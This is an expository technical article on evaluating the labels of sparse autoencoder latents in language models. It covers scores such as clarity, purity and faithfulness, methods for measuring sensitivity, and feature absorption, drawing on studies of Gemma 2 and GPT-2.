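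Responsiveness and purity use natural texts, some from the latent's highest activations and some from lower levels. A judge rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the label, and the tester discards the 1s. To score responsiveness, the tester applies the clarity formula to the texts rated 2 and 0. To score purity, the tester ranks the texts by activation and calculates the average precision, which is roughly the average specificity over all possible thresholds. Unrelated texts near the top of the ranking therefore lower the purity score the most.

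Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent changes what the model writes. The tester scales the latent by several factors and records the share of continuations that express the label. If *R*₀ is the share when the latent is set to zero and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest share at any factor, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\text{max}} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Showing that a latent can push the model to write about a concept does not test either claim about when the latent fires, since the latent could have this effect without firing on most mentions of the concept.

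Separate scores make it easier to see what is wrong with a label. Puri and colleagues describe a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the texts on which the unit fires strongly mention a belt of some kind. Clarity is low because a language model asked for texts about belts mostly writes texts without that expression. Another unit's label captures its main concept, but purity is low, which suggests that the unit is polysemantic.

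Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE latents with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. They conclude that the labels are close to the right concept but not precise enough. The gap widens with SAE size. The table shows average scores for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with labels from Neuronpedia and from Puri and colleagues' own method.

| Labels | Latents | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
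|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite trend, with detection scores generally rising as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The studies used different SAEs and labels, so the contrast could have several causes. One possibility is that latents in larger dictionaries are narrower but their labels don't narrow as much. Testing such labels on random passages where the latent doesn't fire would barely lower their detection scores, but their clarity would fall.

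Clarity has the opposite weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that scores based on generated inputs favour labels that are too specific. If the unit that fires on pets has the label "dog", every text generated from that label activates the unit, so clarity is perfect even though the label leaves out cats. High clarity is therefore convincing evidence for a label only when purity is also high.

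Errors by the judge can also distort responsiveness and purity. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, the two agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated 0. The other 7% is about 16,000 texts, nearly as many as the 19,716 that GPT-4o considered clear examples of a label. GPT-4o mini presumably rated some of the 16,000 as 1, which would exclude them, but the rest would count as examples of the concept, and the latent mostly doesn't fire on them.

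### What each score measures

| Score | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, random silent texts | Makes up half of the score | Affects the score only if the label fits a sizeable share of ordinary text |
| Detection, hard negatives | Makes up half of the score | Exposes over-broad labels, and gives an upper limit if the pool size is known |
| Fuzzing | Tests whether the tokens that fire match the label | Ignores unmarked tokens on which the latent is silent |
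| Contrastive test | Falls if the latent fires on sentences unlike its top examples | Counts a missed instance only if the latent fires on the paired sentence |
| Sorting test | Tests whether top examples predict other firings | Not measured |
| Clarity | Not measured | Measured on written texts, with a bias towards narrow labels |
| Responsiveness and purity | Measured across activation levels | Measured only within a sample chosen by activation |
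| Faithfulness | Not measured | Not measured |
| F1 or correlation, representative sample | Combined with sensitivity | Combined with specificity |

Detection could be much more informative, with no extra work, if researchers reported the results for firing and silent passages separately, together with how often the latent fires. For example, a score of 94.5%, which is good for almost any purpose, could be reported as the label fitting 90% of firing passages and 1% of silent ones, with the latent firing on 0.1% of all passages. A reader could then work out that the latent probably misses most of what its label describes.

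## Finding or generating instances to measure sensitivity

To measure a latent's sensitivity, a tester needs instances of the concept that were chosen without using the latent's activations. A specificity test doesn't need these, because the tester can run the model over a corpus, collect the tokens on which the latent fired, and check each one for the concept. Templeton and colleagues give this as their main difficulty with sensitivity, because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. They add that a latent may represent something narrower than its label, in which case it would not fire on much of the text that a tester selects by that label. This problem grows as latents become more abstract.

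A biased sample distorts measured sensitivity, which is an average over the collected instances. Suppose a latent labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" fires on 90% of passages that name the bridge and 20% of passages that only describe it. If 95% of the collected passages name the bridge, the measured sensitivity is 86.5%. If half do, it is 55%. Only a sample with both kinds in their natural proportions gives the share of real instances that the latent fires on.

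### The Golden Gate Bridge in other languages

As a basic check of sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, removed any English in parentheses, and looked at which latents fired. The bridge latent fired strongly on all the printed examples, which are in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and had the highest average activation of any latent on each.

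The check shows that the latent doesn't depend on the English words, which a list of English top examples couldn't show. But it is a weak measure of sensitivity. Even if the six sentences were independent instances, six successes out of six would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 54%. They are hardly independent, since each is an encyclopedia's definition of the same bridge. Definitions are also about the easiest instances to detect, because they include the subject's name and location. A traveller's remark about fog on the way over to Marin County would be a harder test.

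### Filtering a corpus with Claude

Another approach is to search a large body of ordinary text for instances of the concept. Turner, Jermyn and Batson, of Anthropic's interpretability team, tried this in an informal update from July 2024, using Claude to judge the text. They reason that Claude then only has to recognise instances, whereas writing them would require it to produce every way the concept can appear, in the right proportions.

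Claude received a snippet of text and a description of the concept, such as "Discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds". It wrote out its reasoning about how often the text mentions the concept and how central the concept is, then rated the text's relevance to it from 0 to 10. The researchers first tried this on snippets where the brain sciences latent fired. Different versions of Claude ranked the snippets similarly, and their ratings seldom differed by more than 2 points, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give all-or-nothing ratings. Manual checks were also reassuring.

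Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the four labels that Templeton and colleagues had examined. The researchers ran each snippet through the model inside a 2,048-token context and counted a latent as firing if it was active on any token in the snippet.

The 160,000 snippets contained too few about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that latent's sensitivity. The other three latents mostly did not fire, even on snippets that Claude and human checkers considered highly relevant. The brain sciences latent did not fire anywhere in a passage about the molecules that inhibit axon growth, which Claude had rated 10. The tourist attraction latent did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat, nor the transit latent on a discussion of a city's ring road and tunnel-boring machines, both rated 9.

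These misses are more convincing because a single weak activation in a snippet's 128 tokens would have counted as firing. But this rule also inflates the sensitivity of latents that fire often. A latent that fired on a random 1% of tokens would be active somewhere in 72% of snippets, and one that fired on 0.1% would be active in 12%. When Turner and colleagues ranked every latent by how many snippets rated 9 or 10 it fired on, the three that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted were in the top 0.1% to 10%, far from the most sensitive. The researchers could not interpret the latent that fired on the most transit snippets. The top latent for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies with human subjects. The best result was for tourist attractions. A latent for the history of such places fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10, though not on every snippet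 when the researchers lowered the cut-off. Turner and colleagues plot each latent's specificity beside its sensitivity, which helps to identify latents that are sensitive only because they fire so often.

As in detection, a small error rate in the judge matters when the concept is rare. If 160 of the 160,000 snippets were about a concept and Claude wrongly gave a 9 or 10 to one in a thousand of the others, about half of the collected instances would be false. The missed snippets that Turner and colleagues print are clearly on topic, so judge errors are unlikely to be the main explanation for their result.

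In at least one case, an over-broad label is a better candidate explanation for the missed instances. *Scaling Monosemanticity* prints five top examples for the transit latent, and all of them involve a bridge, a tunnel or an aqueduct. If the latent responds to crossings, a ring road is not an instance of its concept. Turner and colleagues conclude that the labels in *Scaling Monosemanticity* don't describe the latents perfectly. They also found that other latents fire on some of the instances that a labelled latent misses. For example, one fires close to the word "brain" in contexts where the brain sciences latent often doesn't fire. But they could not account for all the clear instances of a concept by combining interpretable latents.

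Filtering takes more ratings as the concept gets rarer. If one snippet in 20,000 mentions the bridge, 160,000 snippets contain about eight instances, and collecting 100 would take about two million ratings. Filtering therefore suits broad concepts, but most latents in a large SAE are narrow.

### Strings chosen from the label

When the corpus contains too few instances, a language model can write them from the label. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 of that model's neurons and to score how well each label predicted the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8.

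The researchers treated a label as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000" and "2001" but also "the year before 2002", so the set is infinite and a test can use only part of it. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit, then wrote a sentence around each one. The neuron missed an instance if its activation was not above zero on any token of the string. To find false firings, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fitted the label. They checked the texts by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

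| | Average over 300 neurons | Matching error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: strings fitting the label on which the neuron fires | 64% | 36% missed instances |
| Specificity: strings activating the neuron that fit the label | 50% | 50% false firings |

Huang and colleagues use the same terms as Oikarinen and colleagues, calling the 64% figure precision and the 50% figure recall. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random.

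These labels were supposedly some of the best, and within the group, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). The cause is the same as in detection with random passages, since GPT-4's score was based on the five passages that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Random passages seldom contain "2001", so the mistake will almost never affect the score. Testing the neuron on a list of strings that fit the label does reveal the mistake, because half of them are "2001".

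The missed strings can also suggest a better label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and the days it misses don't follow "on". Labels about form, such as spelling, had a sensitivity of 78%, compared with 62% for other labels.

A list of strings has its own bias, since every string counts once however common it is. The neuron that fires only on "2000" gets a sensitivity of 50%, but if "2000" were four times as common as "2001" in real text, the neuron would fire on 80% of the occurrences. Both figures are valid, but the first is a share of distinct strings and the second is a share of their occurrences in text. The list also contains only the strings GPT-3.5 generates, which depend on how it interprets a vague label. More than 30% of the labels by Bills and colleagues contain "related to". Under a label such as "mentions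 of pizza and related food items", a tester could reasonably include or leave out mozzarella.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to SAE latents. *SAGE* (2025) defines "generative accuracy" as the share of sentences written from a label that push the latent above half of the highest activation in its top ten examples. Any weaker firing counts as a miss. In the invented Golden Gate example, raising the threshold from zero to half the maximum cut sensitivity from 80% to 38%. *SAEExplainer* includes a prompt for texts of 15 to 30 words that express the exact concept and avoid neighbouring ones. These instructions exclude false instances, but also the marginal and passing mentions that a latent is most likely to miss.

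### Texts generated without a label

If a neuron doesn't fire on a string that fits its label, that counts against the label, because the neuron is part of the model. Tian and colleagues point out that an SAE latent is itself a learned approximation, so the latent may be at fault as well. They therefore leave out the label and have a language model imitate the texts on which the latent fires. They describe the result as the sensitivity one would measure with a perfect label, one precise enough to produce only texts indistinguishable from the originals.

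The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 examples on which the latent fires. Ten are the strongest, and five come from a draw that favours strong activations. Each example is the firing token with the ten tokens before it and the ten after it.
2. Show the 15 examples to GPT-4.1-mini with the firing tokens marked, and ask for new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways that they vary.
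3. Run the model on ten of these new texts.
4. Divide the number of texts on which the latent fires by ten.

One latent fires on the word "resource" in code and in questions about programming. For this latent, GPT-4.1-mini generated texts such as a question about setting up the resource directory in a Python web application. When Tian and colleagues added an automatic label to the prompt in early experiments, the generated texts became less likely to activate the latent. They suspect the labels were too general.

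They tested only latents that had at least 15 examples in the 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of those examples after they were cut to about 21 tokens. They used the second filter because a latent that does not fire on its own shortened examples would probably not fire on imitations of them either.

#### Are the missed texts really instances?

A sensitivity measurement depends on whether the texts that fail to activate a latent resemble those that do. Tian and colleagues showed annotators several examples from one latent next to a new text, without saying where the new text came from. The annotators rated 102 new texts, all for latents with high interpretability scores.

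| Source of the new text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for this latent, latent silent | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
| Real example on which this latent fires | 24 | 83% indistinguishable, 96% indistinguishable or closely related |
| Generated for another latent | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The missed texts did almost as well as the real ones, scoring 4 points lower. The samples are small, so the margin of error on that difference is about 18 points either way. The annotators included one of the paper's authors, although the test was blind. Even if we discard the 21% of missed texts that were not judged indistinguishable from real ones, a latent that fired on five of ten texts would have a sensitivity of about 56% instead of 50%, so poor imitation can't explain most of the misses.

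The annotators judged resemblance, though, and a latent may depend on something people overlook, such as a word's position in the text. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens come before the word that should activate the latent, and in 1.5% none do. Latents failed to fire more often on these texts but still fired on most of them. Eight latents had interpretability scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues say three of these may have failed because the generated texts open with the target word.

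They also checked for copying by looking for shared runs of tokens that end at the firing token. A generated text and a real example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real examples, so GPT-4.1-mini was not reproducing long passages. Its texts resembled each other somewhat more than the real ones did, with 27.9% of generated pairs sharing a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18.0% of real pairs.

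#### Interpretable latents that miss

Tian and colleagues first studied one SAE with about a million latents. It came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They sampled 10,000 latents, and 2,061 passed the filters. Most of these had high sensitivity. Sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often a latent fires (−0.06) and modestly correlated with its interpretability score (0.24).

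The interpretability score comes from the small detection test by Karvonen and colleagues, so a score of at least 0.9 means that the judge made at most one mistake on 14 passages. Of the 1,347 latents that reached it, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, although these counts are only 6% and 2% of the interpretable latents that passed the filters. Latents with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores mostly looked interpretable on inspection, so they attribute the disagreement between the two scores to noise in the judge.

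### What ten texts can show

A sensitivity score from ten texts is itself noisy. If the latent's true sensitivity is *s* and the texts are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ hits}) = \binom{10}{k}\, s^k (1-s)^{10-k}$$

The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of *s* at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the value at which a result at least as low has a 2.5% probability.

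| Texts on which the latent fires | Sensitivity score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 69% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 55% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 35% to 93% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 19% to 81% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 3% to 56% |
| 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 0% to 31% |

A latent that fires on seven of the ten texts could therefore miss most instances of its concept or very few. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the ten texts come from one query and resemble each other more than natural examples do. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side of 70% would take about 80 independent texts.

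If all 1,347 interpretable latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, noise of this size would still make about 44 of them score 0.5 or less. The 82 that did may therefore include a fair number that are only mildly insensitive. Fewer than one would score 0.2 or less, so noise can't account for the 23 that did, although the texts that open with the target word may account for a few.

An average over many latents is much less noisy than a single latent's score. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 485 latents has a standard error of about 0.01. Ten texts per latent are therefore enough to compare SAEs, but too few to establish the sensitivity of a particular latent, such as one that a researcher wants to use to detect harmful requests.

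### Wider dictionaries and the latents left out

Tian and colleagues used such averages to compare 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. Absorption, the loss of instances to more specific latents, probably contributes to this drop. In a second set of smaller SAEs, average sensitivity also fell with width for all seven designs tested, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed to avoid the problems that come with greater width.

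At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 (more latents active per token) had somewhat higher average sensitivity. Tian and colleagues say that sensitivity increases with "sparsity", but they use that word to mean L0, so the less sparse SAEs were more sensitive.

The comparison between widths covers only latents that passed the filters, and the share that failed rises steeply with width.

| Latents in the SAE | Excluded by the 90% filter |
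|---|---|
| 65,000 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 73% |
| 1 million | 79% |

The averages therefore compare about half of the latents in the narrow SAEs with about a fifth of those in the widest. How much this matters depends on what the excluded latents would have scored. Across 112 of the smaller SAEs, the filter removed 36% of latents and raised the average score from 0.83 to 0.98, which implies that the removed latents averaged about 0.55. Tian and colleagues label this score sensitivity, but 0.98 is so high that it may instead be the share of shortened examples on which a latent still fires. Either way, the removed latents would probably do badly on short imitations.

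If the excluded Gemma Scope latents also scored 0.55, the average over all latents would be about 0.74 at a width of 65,000 and 0.62 at a million, and the gap would grow from 7 points to 12. If they all scored 0.93, like the latents that passed at 65,000, the gap would shrink to less than 2 points. So the decline with width is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Tian and colleagues found the same trend with every filter cut-off they tried, and after reweighting the latents so that each SAE had the same distribution of firing rates.

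A latent that needs 50 tokens of context before it fires will not fire on a 21-token excerpt but may still be reliable in a full document, so a low score would not show that it misses its concept in ordinary text. Tian and colleagues filtered out such latents to keep them from looking insensitive, but they acknowledge that the filter also removes more complex latents. Their results describe latents that fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and need only a few words of context. Turner and colleagues avoided the problem by running each snippet inside a longer context.

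### Paraphrases give the opposite trend

Paraphrasing a text on which a latent fires is another way to obtain an instance without using a label. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* and recorded whether the latent still fired on the paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*, the number of latents that a TopK SAE keeps on each token. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of the data.

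| Varied factor | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

In the paraphrase study, sensitivity falls by about 15 points as more latents are allowed to be active, and width makes almost no difference. Tian and colleagues found the opposite on both points. The paraphrase study attributes the decline to rare latents close to the TopK cut-off, where a small change in wording can let another latent outrank them.

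Both studies could be right, because they differ in several ways. The widest SAE in the paraphrase study has less than a fifth as many latents as the narrowest one in Gemma Scope, so the range may be too small for an effect of width to appear. "Rare" also means different things in the two studies. The million-latent SAE that Tian and colleagues examined has an L0 of 107, so its average latent fires on about 0.01% of tokens, and even a "rare" latent from the paraphrase study would fire unusually often by comparison. Raising *k* also makes the average latent fire more often, so the band from 0.5% to 5% can contain different latents in different SAEs.

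Paraphrasing also changes what counts as a miss. A latent for the phrase "don't stop" should not activate when the text becomes "keep going", and the paraphrase study acknowledges that some latents may legitimately encode wording or syntax. Tian and colleagues instead prompt GPT-4.1-mini to preserve every trait the examples share, including wording. In their tests of seven SAE designs, including TopK, sensitivity generally rose with L0, though the results were noisy. Running both tests on the same SAEs would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the test texts.

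## Why latents miss instances of their concept

An SAE can lower its training loss by leaving a latent silent on some instances of the latent's concept. A general latent, such as one for words that start with S, stops firing on a particular word because a latent for that word alone already adds what the general latent would have added to the reconstruction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

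### A latent for S-words that does not fire on "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling because anyone can check a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", ending with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply, and recorded the model's activations on that word's token. For each letter, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. Each probe also provides a direction in the activations that represents, for example, "starts with S".

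In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to represent words that start with S, and it classifies them with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although a probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants such as "SHORT", fires instead.

Latent 1085 also supplies the information about the letter. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to "short" as latent 6510 adds to other words.

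To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the logit for S fell relative to the average for the other letters. The drop was more than 6 for latent 1085, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. The effect of latent 1085 disappeared when they removed the S direction from it and repeated the test.

Testing latent 1085 against its own label would not reveal that its decoder vector also adds information about the first letter, which the label doesn't mention. The latent could still have perfect specificity and sensitivity for the word "short".

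Absorption also matters when controlling a model through its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and activating another letter's. This worked completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because setting a latent to zero has no effect on a token where it was already inactive.

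### Why the loss rewards the gap

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four known features, which are perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 is present in 25% of inputs, and each of the others is present in 5%. When the features occur independently, an SAE with four latents recovers all four exactly.

The researchers then made feature 1 occur only in inputs that also contain feature 0, just as the word "short" never occurs without an initial S. Feature 1 still occurs in 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 now fires only when feature 0 is present without feature 1, so it misses a fifth of its instances. Its sensitivity is 80%, and its specificity stays at 100%. The latent for feature 1 still fires on every instance of that feature, but its decoder vector now points along the sum of the two features.

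The sparsity penalty explains why. When both features are present, the input is *d*₀ + *d*₁, the sum of two orthogonal directions of length 1. Suppose that decoder vectors also have length 1. The SAE can reconstruct the input in two ways:

| Solution | Activations | Reconstruction | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1 and 1 | 1 × *d*₀ + 1 × *d*₁ | 2λ |
| One merged latent | √2 | √2 × (*d*₀ + *d*₁)/√2 | 1.41λ |

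Both solutions give perfect reconstructions, so training favours the merged latent because its penalty is lower. In the toy model, the average penalty from these two features falls from 0.30λ to 0.27λ.

Chanin and colleagues prove a slightly different version, in which the decoder vector can be longer than 1. The merged latent then needs an activation of only 1, so the penalty falls from 2λ to λ. Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, which brings the merged latent's penalty back to 1.41λ.

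The SAE can also reach this solution gradually. Let *δ* be the amount of feature 0 that the merged latent takes over, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. With decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty for an input containing both features is

$$\lambda\left[(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right]$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily from 2λ to 1.41λ as *δ* rises, and the reconstruction is perfect at every step. Training can therefore reach full absorption without the loss ever increasing.

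If the two features were independent, merging them would not help, because feature 1 would occur without feature 0 three times out of four. In those cases, the merged latent would add feature 0 to the reconstruction of an input that doesn't contain it.

Training also favors using one latent instead of two in SAEs without a sparsity penalty. In a TopK SAE, this frees a place for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a larger toy model and a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs.

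### Partial absorption

In a real model, a concept's strength varies between instances. Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary slightly and got the following activations.

| Strength of feature 0 | Strength of feature 1 | Latent for feature 0 | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

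These numbers match the formula above with *δ* at about 0.78. The merged latent contributes a fixed 0.78 of feature 0, and the latent for feature 0 supplies the rest. When feature 0 is weaker than 0.78, there is no remainder to supply, so its latent does not activate.

Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. Whether it counts as a missed instance depends on the firing threshold. With a threshold of zero, the latent misses only the last row of the table. With a threshold of a quarter of its usual activation, it misses every input that contains feature 1.

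Absorption is weaker when the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. When feature 1 (the specific feature) appeared without feature 0 (the general one) in 5% of its occurrences, the latent for feature 0 still fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. Absorption should therefore be most severe when one concept always implies another, as a word implies its first letter, and milder when two concepts only tend to occur together.

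### Splitting, weak instances and the TopK cut-off

Feature splitting can look like absorption in a sensitivity score. In an SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words that start with L, one that fires on lowercase letters and one that fires on capitals. Under the label "starts with L", each misses a large group of instances, but that group is easy to describe, and the two latents together cover the concept. In absorption, the missed instances are individual words that have nothing in common except that each has a latent of its own.

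A latent can also miss an instance because the concept is only weakly present, so the encoder's output stays below zero or below the firing threshold. This can happen without another latent firing in its place. *SynthSAEBench* provides some evidence for this using artificial activations. Making feature strength more variable lowered F1 for every SAE design tested, and the paper attributes this to weak occurrences that are hard to distinguish from the overlap between other features.

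In a TopK SAE, finally, the limit of *k* latents can exclude one that has a positive score on an instance.

| Cause of the missed instance | What happens on that instance | Which instances the latent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | A narrower latent for the same concept fires | A group that is easy to describe |
| Absorption | A more specific latent fires and adds the general concept's direction | Seemingly arbitrary cases |
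| Weak instance | The concept's direction is only faintly present | Faint or ambiguous cases |
| TopK cut-off | Other latents take all *k* places | Depends on what else the text contains |

The same latent can have several of these problems, and its gaps alone don't identify the cause. For example, the Arabic latent doesn't fire on "al-", where another Arabic latent does, which would fit either splitting or absorption.

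### Measuring absorption by setting latents to zero

To count cases of absorption, Chanin and colleagues need to separate them from other kinds of miss. Their method has five steps for each letter.

1. Train the probe for the letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the main latents for the letter. A classifier that may use only one latent picks the best one. The researchers then allow it a second, a third and so on, and keep each addition that raises F1 by more than 0.03.
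3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much each latent affects the model's spelling answer. The token counts as absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
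5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The second step avoids counting feature splitting as misses. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01, so both the lowercase and the uppercase latent count as main latents. A token counts as missed only if neither activates on it.

The absorption rate includes only misses that have a clear absorbing latent, so it can be lower than the share of instances that the main latents miss. Suppose the probe classifies 1,000 S-words correctly, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 40 of those misses have a clear absorbing latent. The absorption rate is 4%, while the main latents miss 15%. The other 110 misses could come from weak instances, from several latents that share the absorption, or from something else.

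Chanin and colleagues describe their absorption metric as conservative. It counts a case only when the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and say that requiring the dominant latent to lead by any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 should work as well as the 1.0 they used.

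The method also works only in the first 18 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Around that point, the model moves information about the first letter from the word's token to the end of the prompt, where it makes its prediction, so setting a latent on the word's token to zero in a later layer has little effect on the answer, whatever the latent represents.

### SAEBench's version

Karvonen and colleagues wanted an absorption score for every layer, so they replaced the test on the model's answer with a measurement of directions. Let *p* be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Latent *i* contributes *f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ · *p*) to that direction, where *f*ᵢ is its activation and *d*ᵢ its decoder vector. Add up these contributions for the main latents to get *M*, and for the other latents that contribute a positive amount to get *A*. If the main latents supply less of the probe's direction than the model's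 activations contain, the token's score is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise the score is zero. The SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues report one minus this average, so higher is better.

They made the change partly because they had inspected examples by hand and found that absorption was often partial or shared among several latents. In some SAEs, most cases were of these kinds. In the toy model, when both features have strength 1, the latent for feature 0 contributes 0.22 to that feature and the merged latent contributes 0.78, so this input scores 0.78 on SAEBench's metric. Chanin and colleagues' original metric would not count this input because the main latent fires, and a sensitivity test with a threshold of zero would not count it as a miss. SAEBench's score therefore measures how much of a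 concept's direction comes from latents other than the main ones, and it can be high even if the main latents fire on every instance.

The method can require a minimum contribution, a minimum cosine similarity and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the published default settings effectively switch off all three. Any latent that happens to overlap slightly with the probe's direction adds to *A*, while latents that overlap in the opposite direction don't reduce it. Part of the score could therefore come from chance overlap.

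### Rates, and how they depend on width and L0

Both metrics show more absorption in sparser SAEs and, for most designs, in wider ones. A blog post with public code by kubadvorak, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, gives figures for one set of Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first-letter absorption rate averaged 3.2% and fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. The same measurement for last letters gave a curve of similar shape. These rates are about a third of those that Karvonen and colleagues report for SAEs they trained with the same design.

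Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse with size for every design, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE. This may be because a larger dictionary has room for more single-word latents, each of which can absorb the word's first letter. The original ReLU design absorbed more than any of the newer ones.

The 3.2% absorption rate is small compared with the errors of the first-letter latents. Latent 6510 has an F1 of 0.81, which would mean it misses about a third of S-words if all its errors were missed instances. Some of its errors are probably false firings, and the 3.2% comes from a different layer, but Chanin and colleagues also call absorption only a partial explanation for low sensitivity.

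The rates also count each token in the model's vocabulary once, however often it appears in text. If SAEs mostly give single-word latents to common words, absorption will make a first-letter latent miss a larger share of occurrences than of tokens.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but lowers specificity. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, first-letter latents had high specificity and low sensitivity when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied by letter. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. No latent matched the probe at any setting.

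### Where the two absorption metrics disagree

Most of what researchers know about absorption comes from studies of first letters, so kubadvorak applied both metrics to another property that a program can check, whether a word starts with a capital. The projection metric was stricter here than SAEBench's default because it required a single latent to dominate. It detected a dominant latent on 12% of 130 candidate tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction and 53% for spelling. The metric that sets latents to zero detected no absorption in 727 candidate tokens for Gemma 2 2B or in 273 for the larger Gemma 2 9B.

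Gemma 2 9B answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, so inability to do the task doesn't explain the zero absorption rate. At the same layer, the method did find absorption for spelling, at a rate of 4.5%. kubadvorak concludes that the projection metric over-reports for capitalisation, probably because the SAE spreads that property over several latents.

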